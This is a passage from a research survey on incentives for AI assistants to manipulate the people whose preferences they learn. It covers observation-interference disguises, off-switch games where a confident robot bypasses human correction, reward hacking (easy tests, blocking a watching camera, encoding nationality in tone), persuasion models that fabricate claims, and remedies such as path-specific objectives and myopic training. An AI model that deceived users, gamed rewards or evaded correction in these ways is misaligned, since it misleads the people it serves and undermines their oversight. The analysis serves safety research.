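An agent may also gain by influencing what other agents learn. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) illustrates this with two teams during a pandemic, each made up of a person and an AI assistant. Each assistant has to learn its goal from what the people say about which of two vaccines they prefer. The assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team keeps quiet about their real preference. The other assistant then learns the wrong goal, which benefits the threatening assistant's team.

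Ward and colleagues propose a *shared value prior*, the assumption that everyone wants roughly the same thing. The other person's answer is then evidence about what the assistant's own human wants, so the assistant has a reason to listen to it instead of suppressing it.

Let θ be the weight a person gives to the first vaccine, with 1 − θ for the second. Making 90 doses of the first is worth 90θ and making 50 of each is worth 50, so making only the first is better only when θ is above 5/9. Suppose the assistant's own human prefers the first vaccine and the other person prefers the second, so their weights lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If the assistant assumes that the weights differ by less than 1/18, its own human's weight must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, and it should make 50 of each. This is why the paper requires the assumed difference to be no more than 1/18.

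The benefit is small even in this example. When θ is between 1/2 and 5/9, making 90 doses of the first vaccine is worth between 45 and 50, so learning about the other person's preference improves the result by at most 5. A stronger reason to manipulate would outweigh this benefit. The assumption may also be false, since people on opposing teams often want different things.

Ward (2022), in an informal summary with the same title, proves that manipulation can prevent an observer from learning anything about a person's preferences from their behaviour. This happens when a manipulator can make the person behave in any way it likes and its choice does not depend on what the person wants. Even if no manipulation occurs, the behaviour can be uninformative if the observer cannot tell whether the person has been manipulated.

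Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the shared value prior is at best a temporary solution. Once the assistant has learned all it can about its own goal, the other person's answers are no longer useful to it, and it can start manipulating them. Ward agreed that this is a problem and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, perhaps by modelling preferences as changing over time. The assumption protects people from being silenced by making them valuable as sources of evidence, but both papers warn that it could also lead an assistant to treat the other person as an "information pump" and interrogate them for everything they know.

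### When preferences really do change

An uninfluenceable learning process needs a fixed fact to learn, and a person whose wishes keep changing may not provide one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops the assumption of a single correct reward. In its model, the person's reward function is part of the situation and can change in response to what the AI does. For example, someone who has learned to love opera may score an evening at the opera differently than they would have a year earlier. The paper shows that in such settings, existing alignment methods can systematically reward an AI for influencing people in questionable ways.

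*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that interaction changes people and tries to limit how far and how fast. It compares a person's preferences under the AI's policy with those the person would have developed under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference over the whole period and the change in any single step. The baseline has the same role as the default policy in counterfactual learning and is just as hard to choose. The paper suggests that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor, who also changes students.

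Such a limit would restrain an assistant that praises noodles every day for a month, but it would do little about one that pretends the kitchen is closing, because a trick can make a person reveal a preference without changing it.

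## Assistants that alter what a person sees in order to learn preferences

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the three principles it follows: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

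At the start of the game, chance picks a *reward parameter*, written θ, which stands for whatever the person cares about in the task. Only the person sees it. The person and the assistant then act, together or in turn, and each step gives both of them the same reward:

R(state of the world, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

The assistant has to infer θ from what the person does.

The game removes two of the incentives that other agents have. First, θ is drawn at random before the assistant's first move, and no later action can change it. If the dinner assistant praises pizza for a month, it may change what the person orders, but each dinner is still scored by θ. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Second, the game gives no reward for information itself, so the assistant benefits from asking a question only if the answer improves what it does next.

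Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, say that assistance games also remove incentives for deception that exist in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. An assistant trained with RLHF can gain by fooling the rater, but in an assistance game its reward depends on the person's preferences, θ, regardless of what anyone believes.

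*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant does best by letting the user see its failures. The assistant tries to install software on a remote machine, and the attempt works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. The machine keeps a log only if the assistant turns logging on. Without a log, the experiment averages −0.5 points, so the user does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5. Earlier work, by contrast, found that RLHF can reward hiding failures.

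But the same paper also shows that an assistant with exactly the user's goals may do best by misleading her.

### Disguising a choice

Emmons and colleagues study games between a person and an assistant in which neither sees everything. They call an assistant's action *observation interference* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative view. They use Blackwell's method of comparing experiments, under which one view is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second, but not the reverse.

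In the main example, a user picks one of two machines, or nodes, in a computing cluster to run a job. Some nodes are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), which may come from AMD or Intel. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for another of her jobs. It doesn't know which type she prefers, and the type matters far more than the brand of processor.

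Today both available nodes are CPU nodes, one AMD and one Intel. If the assistant shows them as they are, the user picks her favourite brand, which doesn't show whether she prefers GPUs. If the assistant makes one look like a GPU node, her choice reveals that preference. The dinner assistant's story about the kitchen closing works the same way.

The paper gives 1 point for a suitable node today and 10 for the right type of node later. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer GPUs or CPUs, and the disguise hides the brands, so she gets her favourite only half the time.

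| What the assistant does | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the nodes as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one as a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows them as they are and asks about GPUs | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the cost of asking |

The disguise loses the user half a point today and gains her 5 points later. It stops being worthwhile once the assistant is 95% sure of her preference, because a guess would then lose only half a point on average. Nor would it be worthwhile if the later job were worth less than 1 point. An agent rewarded for information gain has no such limit. It would disguise the node even if there were no later job, because the disguise earns it 1 bit and the honest display earns it nothing.

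Asking the user is better than the disguise unless the question lowers the user's payoff by more than half a point. Emmons and colleagues agree that asking is sensible for a single decision, but say they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden. This defence is stronger if each decision depends on a different preference. If the decisions are alike, a single answer about GPUs would serve for every later job, because θ never changes.

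### People who simply choose what they like

The disguise works because the user *acts naively* in the paper's sense: when her choice has no effect on the state of the world, she takes the option with the best immediate reward. A more calculating user could help the assistant without any disguise. Faced with two CPU nodes, she could take the first if she preferred GPUs and the second if she preferred CPUs, whatever their brands. This loses half a point on average and gains 10.5, the same as with the disguise. But she and the assistant would need to have agreed beforehand on what each choice meant, and she would have to pass up a node she likes to send the message.

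Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of strategies requires either that the person use her choices as a code or that the assistant interfere with what she sees. This is true even if the assistant can send her any message, because she has the information that the assistant lacks.

The paper proves that with free and unlimited communication in both directions, the assistant does not need to interfere with what the person sees to learn her preferences, because she can tell it what she wants. There is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant never interferes and the person chooses naively, taking what she sees at face value.

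The researchers doubt that this solves the problem in practice. In discussing a related theorem about messages from the assistant to the person, they note that communication takes people time and effort, and that the two sides will sometimes misunderstand each other. They therefore expect interference to matter even where an assistant can send text messages. The theorem also shows only that an honest solution is among the best ones, not that training will find it. When questions take time or effort, the disguise can again be the better strategy.

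Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though she will be less certain. A user who knew that some GPU nodes were fakes would take that into account. But few users of real software know its policy in this sense, and in the cluster example the assistant deliberately gives a false belief to anyone who believes the display.

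### Hiding options and simplifying them

The paper describes two other motives for interference, neither of which involves learning what the person wants.

An assistant may interfere to pass on something it knows. In one example, a user lists the available versions of a piece of software, and only the assistant knows which work with her other programs. If it can't talk to her, its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion removes information, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge the assistant's whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference. They describe this result as an extension of the value-of-information theorem to two cooperating players. The result doesn't rule out interference in the cluster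 example, because the solution without interference there needs the user's code.

The other motive is to help someone who makes mistakes. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth nothing, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She would learn which is better and by how much from a long manual, but only which is better from a short summary. The paper assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and almost never when it is 7. With the summary, she expects an average difference of 4 and picks the wrong setting about 2% of the time. Her expected utility is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

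This gain is less than 2% and depends on how error-prone she is. The researchers show that the summary is never better than the manual for a person who chooses nearly at random.

They also ran a simulation of both motives. A person must choose one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. It can't tell her what it knows, but it can hide up to four products before she chooses. The researchers varied how reliably she picks the highest number she can see and how many of the second numbers the assistant sees, and ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

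When the assistant knew none of the second numbers, hiding more products always lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding. If the person chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products and in effect choose for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding too many wasted what she knew. The rules of the game allow an exact calculation for the two extremes. These are the average payoffs when the assistant knows two of the second numbers:

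| Products hidden | Person picks at random | Person always picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

So hiding the product that looks worst to the assistant helps slightly even when the person is perfectly reliable. The simulation doesn't test disguises like the one in the cluster, because the assistant never has to find out what the person wants. Emmons and colleagues leave that case, and tests with real people, to future work.

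### The off switch

Treating a person's choices as information can also make an assistant safer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that could take some action but doesn't know the value, U, of that action to a person. The robot can act without asking her, which is worth U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

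A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is positive. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the benefit of every good action and avoids every bad one. Compared with its next-best option, waiting gains it the smaller of two amounts:

- the probability that U is positive, times its average value when it is
- the probability that U is negative, times the average loss when it is

Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it has a definite reason to keep the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free information.

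That information is worth less as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10. The last column is for a person who makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whatever is at stake.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits for a person who never errs | Waits for a person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
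| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is 60% confident, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 4 points more than acting. The advantage falls to half a point at 95% confidence and to zero at 100%. With the fallible judge, the robot does better by bypassing her once it is more than 90% confident, because its confidence in its own choice then exceeds its confidence in hers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot which is certain of U should wait only if the person is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person sends signals about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

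An assistant that is good at learning preferences therefore loses its reason to accept correction as it learns, whether it asks honest questions or stages tests. This is harmless if what it has learned is right, but a confident assistant has the same incentive to bypass people when it is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't rely on uncertainty about the goal. It would give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it was neutral about how long it runs.

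The person's decision can still be useful after the robot learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that she may know facts about the world that the robot lacks, so even a robot that knows her preferences perfectly could take an action that she can see would be disastrous.

### Telling the person more can reduce her say

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving a person more information can lead an assistant to defer to her less. This can happen when each knows something the other doesn't. If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without any loss, and if the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer.

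In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files from a user's computer. The code is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and only the assistant knows which. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and only she can find out which. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
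|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user knows only the first digit of her version. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to agree only if she has 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If she checks and learns the full version number, and the assistant still asks every time, the average rises to 7/6. It rises further, to 4/3, if the assistant runs type A code without asking and consults her only about type B. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, so she can safely agree on version 1.1 as well as 2.0. Although she is better informed, she no longer has a say in half the cases. If she has version 1.1 and the code is type A, she loses 2 points without being consulted.

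Communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always wait for her decision. But when it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it switch from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Garber and colleagues also consider people who learn nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving these people more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep them uninformed.

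In all of these cases except the last, having more information or more messages never lowers the best achievable payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that these cases may still be a problem, because the model's payoff may not capture everything the person wants. For instance, she may want to be consulted about her own computer even when the average result is slightly worse.

### Whether the reward counts the trick itself

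A defender of assistance games could say the same about the disguised node. If the user minds being tricked, her dislike belongs in the shared reward, and the assistant would trick her only when the benefit to her outweighed that dislike. In the cluster example, with no way to ask, the disguise is ahead by 4.5 points, so a dislike of more than 4.5 points would make it not worthwhile. If the assistant could ask, with a penalty of 2 points, a dislike of more than 1.5 points would be enough.

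*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers some support for this reply. It argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between two histories with the same outcome if it followed a person's request in one and ignored it in the other. Similarly, an assistant that cared about a user's wishes would care how it had learned about them. The formal definition of observation interference leaves out such concerns because it compares only actions with the same immediate reward. If a disguise itself upset the user, it would no longer count as interference under that definition, even though it would still trick the user.

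The reply is right about what an ideal reward would contain, but it is less reassuring when the assistant doesn't know θ, because the assistant then doesn't know how much the user dislikes being tricked. Suppose that three users in four don't mind and the fourth minds by 12 points. The average dislike is 3 points, which is less than the 4.5 points that tricking gains over an honest display, so an assistant that can't ask will trick everyone. The fourth user ends up with −1.5 points instead of the 6 she would get from an honest display. Questions that take away only 2 points help here too, since asking gives everyone 9 points, while tricking everyone gives an average of 7.5.

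The problem is worse if the designers leave out the user's dislike of being tricked. Suppose θ covers only her preferences about processors, and being tricked makes her 8 points worse off. The assistant counts 10.5 points for the disguise, but the user gets only 2.5. Her complaints can't correct this, because no value of θ means "she hates being tricked". The assistant would have to interpret them as something else, perhaps a mistake or a new fact about her taste in processors. The off-switch game suggests that once the assistant had settled on an explanation, it would also see less reason to let her intervene.

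### What recent assistants count

The first large assistance games have used simple rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person knows the design, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The person and the assistant both earn 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

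A simulated person working alone had completed 71% of the house after about 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the house was 80% complete after 158 building actions by the person. The assistant also learned from corrections: when it had built some walls too high, the person broke one extra block and the assistant removed the rest. In tests with real people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. These results show that an assistant can work well while uncertain about a very complicated goal. They don't test the claim about deception, because the person in the model sees the whole building site, so the assistant has nothing to disguise.

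*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines a conversational assistance game in which a user makes an ambiguous request and the assistant can either act or ask a question. The paper's method, REVOIR, keeps a short list of guesses about what the user means. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers and estimates how much better its response would be afterward. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty assigned to the exchange.

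The researchers compared this with a version that chose questions by information gain, as many earlier systems do. The two measures differ when an answer would not affect what the assistant does, as in the earlier coin toss with no bet. They also tested a version that asked questions until it was sure enough. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, with all three versions using GPT-5.4-mini, both alternatives answered about as accurately as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

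REVOIR also asked less when users could correct it afterward, since a correction supplies the same information as an answer. None of the other methods did this.

Treating information as a means therefore protects users from pointless questions. Whether it also protects them from manipulative ones depends on what the assistant is penalized for. In the factual task, the penalty for a message is zero up to a set number of words and then rises with length, so a short misleading question would be penalized no more than a short honest one. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because the assistant couldn't change what the simulated users saw, and those users answered according to a fixed intention. The researchers' proof that a question can't make things worse likewise assumes that it changes only what the assistant knows. They name tests with real users as an important next step. *Learning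 to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) brings the same value-of-information approach into training, and limits the assistant to the amount of effort that each user chooses to put in. Users can therefore control how much questioning they get, but they can't control what kind of questions the assistant asks.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee on how well a person and an assistant learn to cooperate over many rounds. Over time, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The person must follow an algorithm too, and must sometimes choose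 an action to inform the assistant, which a naive user in the cluster example doesn't do. The guarantee allows preferences to vary from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is settled before play begins. If preferences can respond to earlier rounds, the paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well.

Conversations often change what people want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that a user describes in ordinary language and that can evolve as she talks. Its assistant keeps a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities throughout the dialogue, which made its behaviour fit people's preferences better than simply giving the model the conversation so far. Letting goals evolve is more realistic than treating them as fixed, but if the game scores the assistant by the user's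 final goals, the assistant can again gain by changing them.

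## Cutting the route from the agent's actions to what it learns about

An assistant has a reason to change someone's tastes only if its messages affect those tastes and the tastes affect its reward. Designers can remove that reason by breaking either link. Researchers find these links by drawing *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for its reward, and the rest for other relevant variables.

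### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Suppose the dinner assistant sends a message, hears an answer, guesses which dish the person will want next week, and earns reward if the guess is right. Its diagram has six arrows:

- message → taste
- message → answer
- taste → answer
- taste → reward
- answer → guess
- guess → reward

Everitt and colleagues published rules for reading such diagrams in 2019. The reader first deletes the arrows from any observation that could not improve the agent's decision. The agent can then gain from a change in a variable only if one can follow the remaining arrows from that variable to the reward.

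An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when a route leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and must decide whether to run his sprinkler. He has this incentive over the grass, because the sprinkler affects it and he cares how green it is. He doesn't have it over the weather, because his sprinkler can't change the weather, even though he would gain by controlling it. He also doesn't have it over when his newspaper arrives, because he would gain nothing by controlling that. The dinner assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the person's taste, through the route message → taste → reward.

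It also has an incentive to influence her answer, but for a different reason. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories someone should eat. The program would benefit if the user exercised more, which is an incentive for control because exercise improves fitness directly. It would also benefit from better tracker firmware, but only because a more accurate step count would improve its own recommendation, which makes this an incentive for information. On the diagram, a route that provides information passes through the agent's decision, while a route that provides control bypasses it.

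The person's answer affects the reward only through the assistant's guess, so changing the answer benefits the assistant only if it learns more from the new answer. Her taste affects the reward without going through the guess, and persuasion works by changing her taste. Honest questions and staged tests both work through her answer.

A diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or what change the agent will try to cause. For example, the arrows are the same for a certainty reward and an information-gain reward, but the assistant gains under the first by making her taste more predictable, and can gain under the second by first making it less predictable.

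In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), language models could earn reward only by shifting the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, one model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. On one set of test cases, the models went from making up about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

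Designers can sometimes break a link physically. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that earns reward for correctly answering questions about the future. If investors trust it, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may cause the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*, tosses a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later checks it against the facts and sets the reward. The system can therefore earn reward only from answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by using its answers to influence events.

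This works for forecasts because the true answer becomes available whether or not anyone reads the prediction. But the dinner assistant can learn from its questions only if they reach the person, so designers must instead change what the reward counts.

### Scoring what she wanted beforehand

The simplest change is to reward the assistant for knowing the preferences the person had before the conversation began. Its messages can't affect those preferences, so it gets no reward for persuasion.

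To train an assistant this way, designers need to know her earlier taste. They could ask her before the assistant does, but asking can also shape a preference. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research on this. People favour a medical treatment more when it is described by the chance of survival than by the equivalent chance of death. Their preferences also differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If she had no settled view about noodles until someone asked, the way the questionnaire was written partly determines the "true" label. Still, the assistant cannot bias the label through a questionnaire it did not write.

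An old label also goes out of date. An assistant that knows only what a user wanted to eat in January may suggest the wrong dinner in June, even if nobody has manipulated her.

### Withholding credit for effects through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one example. They remove the agent's incentive to control these beliefs instead of trying to write a reward for the right ones.

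The designer picks a default action, such as saying nothing, and estimates how the delicate state would develop after it. The agent's score for an action a is then

U(a, Z after the default action)

where U is the usual reward and Z is the delicate state. The rest of the world responds to what the agent really does, but the calculation treats the person as if the agent had taken the default action.

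In the dinner example, her taste is the delicate state, and it starts at even odds. The table shows the assistant's chance of earning the reward for a correct guess, using the figures from the earlier example.

| What the assistant does | Ordinary reward | No credit for effects through her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 80% | 80% |
| Persuade | 95% | 50% |
| Persuade, then ask | 95% | 80% |
| Stage a test | 99% | 99% |

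Persuasion no longer helps, and asking is as valuable as before. The staged test also keeps its full value.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt test the path-specific objective on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path however hard it pushes, so it has no reason to push and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short way, and nothing in the objective gives it a reason to help.

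The designer can estimate the default course of the delicate state in three ways: simulate a harmless policy, apply a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold the state at its current value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier remedies, including counterfactual reward learning, are special cases of their method. They also tried all three estimates in a simulated news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Each reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time.

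The simulated users' interests still drifted, even when recommendations were random. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed correctly in the right places but stays together if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. The simulated users' interests were not stable, because accurate recommendations kept showing them the same topics. Nobody knows how to prove that real people's political views are stable.

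To use the method, designers must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, which is an ethical choice, and draw a correct diagram of how everything interacts. Beyond a single time step, they can't measure the required effects by experiment, because no experiment can make a person respond to one action while the rest of the world responds to another, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions.

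### Training the agent to look no further than the next reward

Myopic training credits each of the assistant's messages only with the reward that immediately follows it. This removes the incentive to run a campaign that would make the user predictable next month, but it also removes the incentive to make useful plans whose benefits come later.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the useful plans. Their agent maximizes its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must judge by whether the plan looks good, not by how it turns out. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

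In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, much like an assistant that simplifies a person's taste before predicting it. The myopic model appeared to do worse by the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests. In another experiment, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole but could score twice by blocking the camera that watched it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that an ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and the myopic one never did.

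These agents had overseers with good foresight. When Heath replaced the exact approval with a trained classifier, the best version still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. This is weak evidence against learned approval because the training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the method still lets the agent gain by making the overseer think well of a bad action. The original problem also returns if approval depends on results. They demonstrated this with a model that summarized loan applications and was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. When approval depended on the decisions a frozen copy of the model then made, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

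Myopia also doesn't help when a single step of manipulation is enough to earn the reward, as with the dinner assistant's story about the kitchen closing. *Position* (2026) argues that chatbot training already has this problem. People compare single responses, and training on their choices reinforces agreeing with users and accepting their view of things, sometimes at the expense of their longer-term interests.

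There may be no obvious safe horizon between one step and a lifetime. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, a shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence that take many steps and makes others not worth the initial loss of reward. But it can also leave the later downsides of influence out of account, as with clickbait. In the paper's main example, Bob hates conspiracy videos until he has watched one. The first video reduces the system's reward by 100 points and each later one adds 100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist produces a net gain from the third step.

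Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds a similar threshold for an adviser that earns reward from a person's approval and can encourage reliance on its advice. In one example, the adviser that earns the most reward never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but does not undo harm from advice the person has already taken. Oberman models how much of the advice people follow and leaves for future work how their wants change.

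### How training can bring the incentive back

An agent trained to maximize only its next reward may still learn to invest in future rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. For example, a recommender could predict clicks better if it drove away users who are hard to predict, but a myopic learning algorithm never learns that driving them away improves its predictions. The paper examines whether changing the training procedure, but not the reward, can reveal such an incentive.

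They built a very simple test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, so a truly myopic agent should defect every time. It would then earn −0.5 per round, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice that makes the agent's future easier, such as spending today's conversation on persuasion.

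Ordinary myopic learners passed the test by defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common technique that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners cooperated. A learner that happens to cooperate improves its own later situation, scores well, and gets copied, even though its learning rule doesn't take future rewards into account. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

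It happened even when the copying took place after every round, which is too soon for a learner to benefit from cooperating. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, and is already benefiting from that. The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it gave no weight to future rewards.

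A second test used prediction instead of rewards for actions. The learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one stopped the other from varying at the next step. This is a small example of the control term in a certainty reward. Ordinary training produced honest predictions, but population-based training again often did not.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. They train the learners in separate instances of the environment and move each to a different instance after every step, so any investment a learner makes benefits the next one. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

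Swapping failed in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the experiment and found that swapping slowed the drift at first but later increased it, because the recommenders eventually became more accurate. They point out that swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because each learner returns to the same users after a full rotation.

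A diagram of a single decision can miss this kind of problem. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of an *actor-critic* system, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor is rewarded only by the critic's score, so its own diagram contains no route through the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control that state.

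How the company chooses between versions of the dinner assistant matters as much as the training algorithm. If it trains twenty versions on one reply at a time, then keeps the one whose customers are easiest to predict after a month, it rewards versions for persuading customers over that month to become more predictable.

### What freezing the target leaves open

These remedies all address the route through the person's taste. The route through her answer has to stay, because without it the assistant could learn nothing. The assistant therefore still gains 0.28 bits by asking an honest question and 0.92 bits by pretending the kitchen is about to close.

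Designers could subtract a penalty for staged tests, but in this example the penalty would have to exceed 0.64 bits, more than twice the reward for an honest question. It would also have to grow with the uncertainty about the target. Eight equally likely dishes carry 3 bits of uncertainty, so the reward for an unpleasant test could be much larger. A flat ban on staged tests avoids the need to calculate a penalty, provided that designers can describe what they are banning.

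They can also narrow the gap by making honest questions more informative. If she had time to think and answered correctly 95% of the time, asking would gain 0.71 bits and the trick's advantage would shrink to 0.21 bits. This is one practical use for the free communication that Emmons and colleagues discuss.

Path-specific objectives could go further if designers also treated her beliefs about the kitchen as delicate. The assistant would then calculate its reward as if she still knew the kitchen was open, so pretending otherwise would gain it nothing. But an honest question also works by changing what is on her mind, so designers would have to specify which beliefs a question may change. An assistant with enough control could still close the kitchen early for real. She would then face a choice she had not asked for, even though she believed nothing false.

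A person or a second program could instead approve each question before the assistant sends it. The experiments with loan summaries suggest that, for this to work, the approver should judge whether the question is fair to ask and should not see how much similar questions have revealed. Otherwise, approval becomes another reward for information. The approver also needs to know the facts, because a message saying that the kitchen closes in five minutes looks fair to someone who cannot check.

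### People who change for good reasons

The hardest objection to a fixed target is that people change through conversation, and often should. Someone may try a new dish because a friend praised it, or give up a political opinion after hearing a good argument. An assistant whose target was only that person's earlier views would treat this progress as an error.

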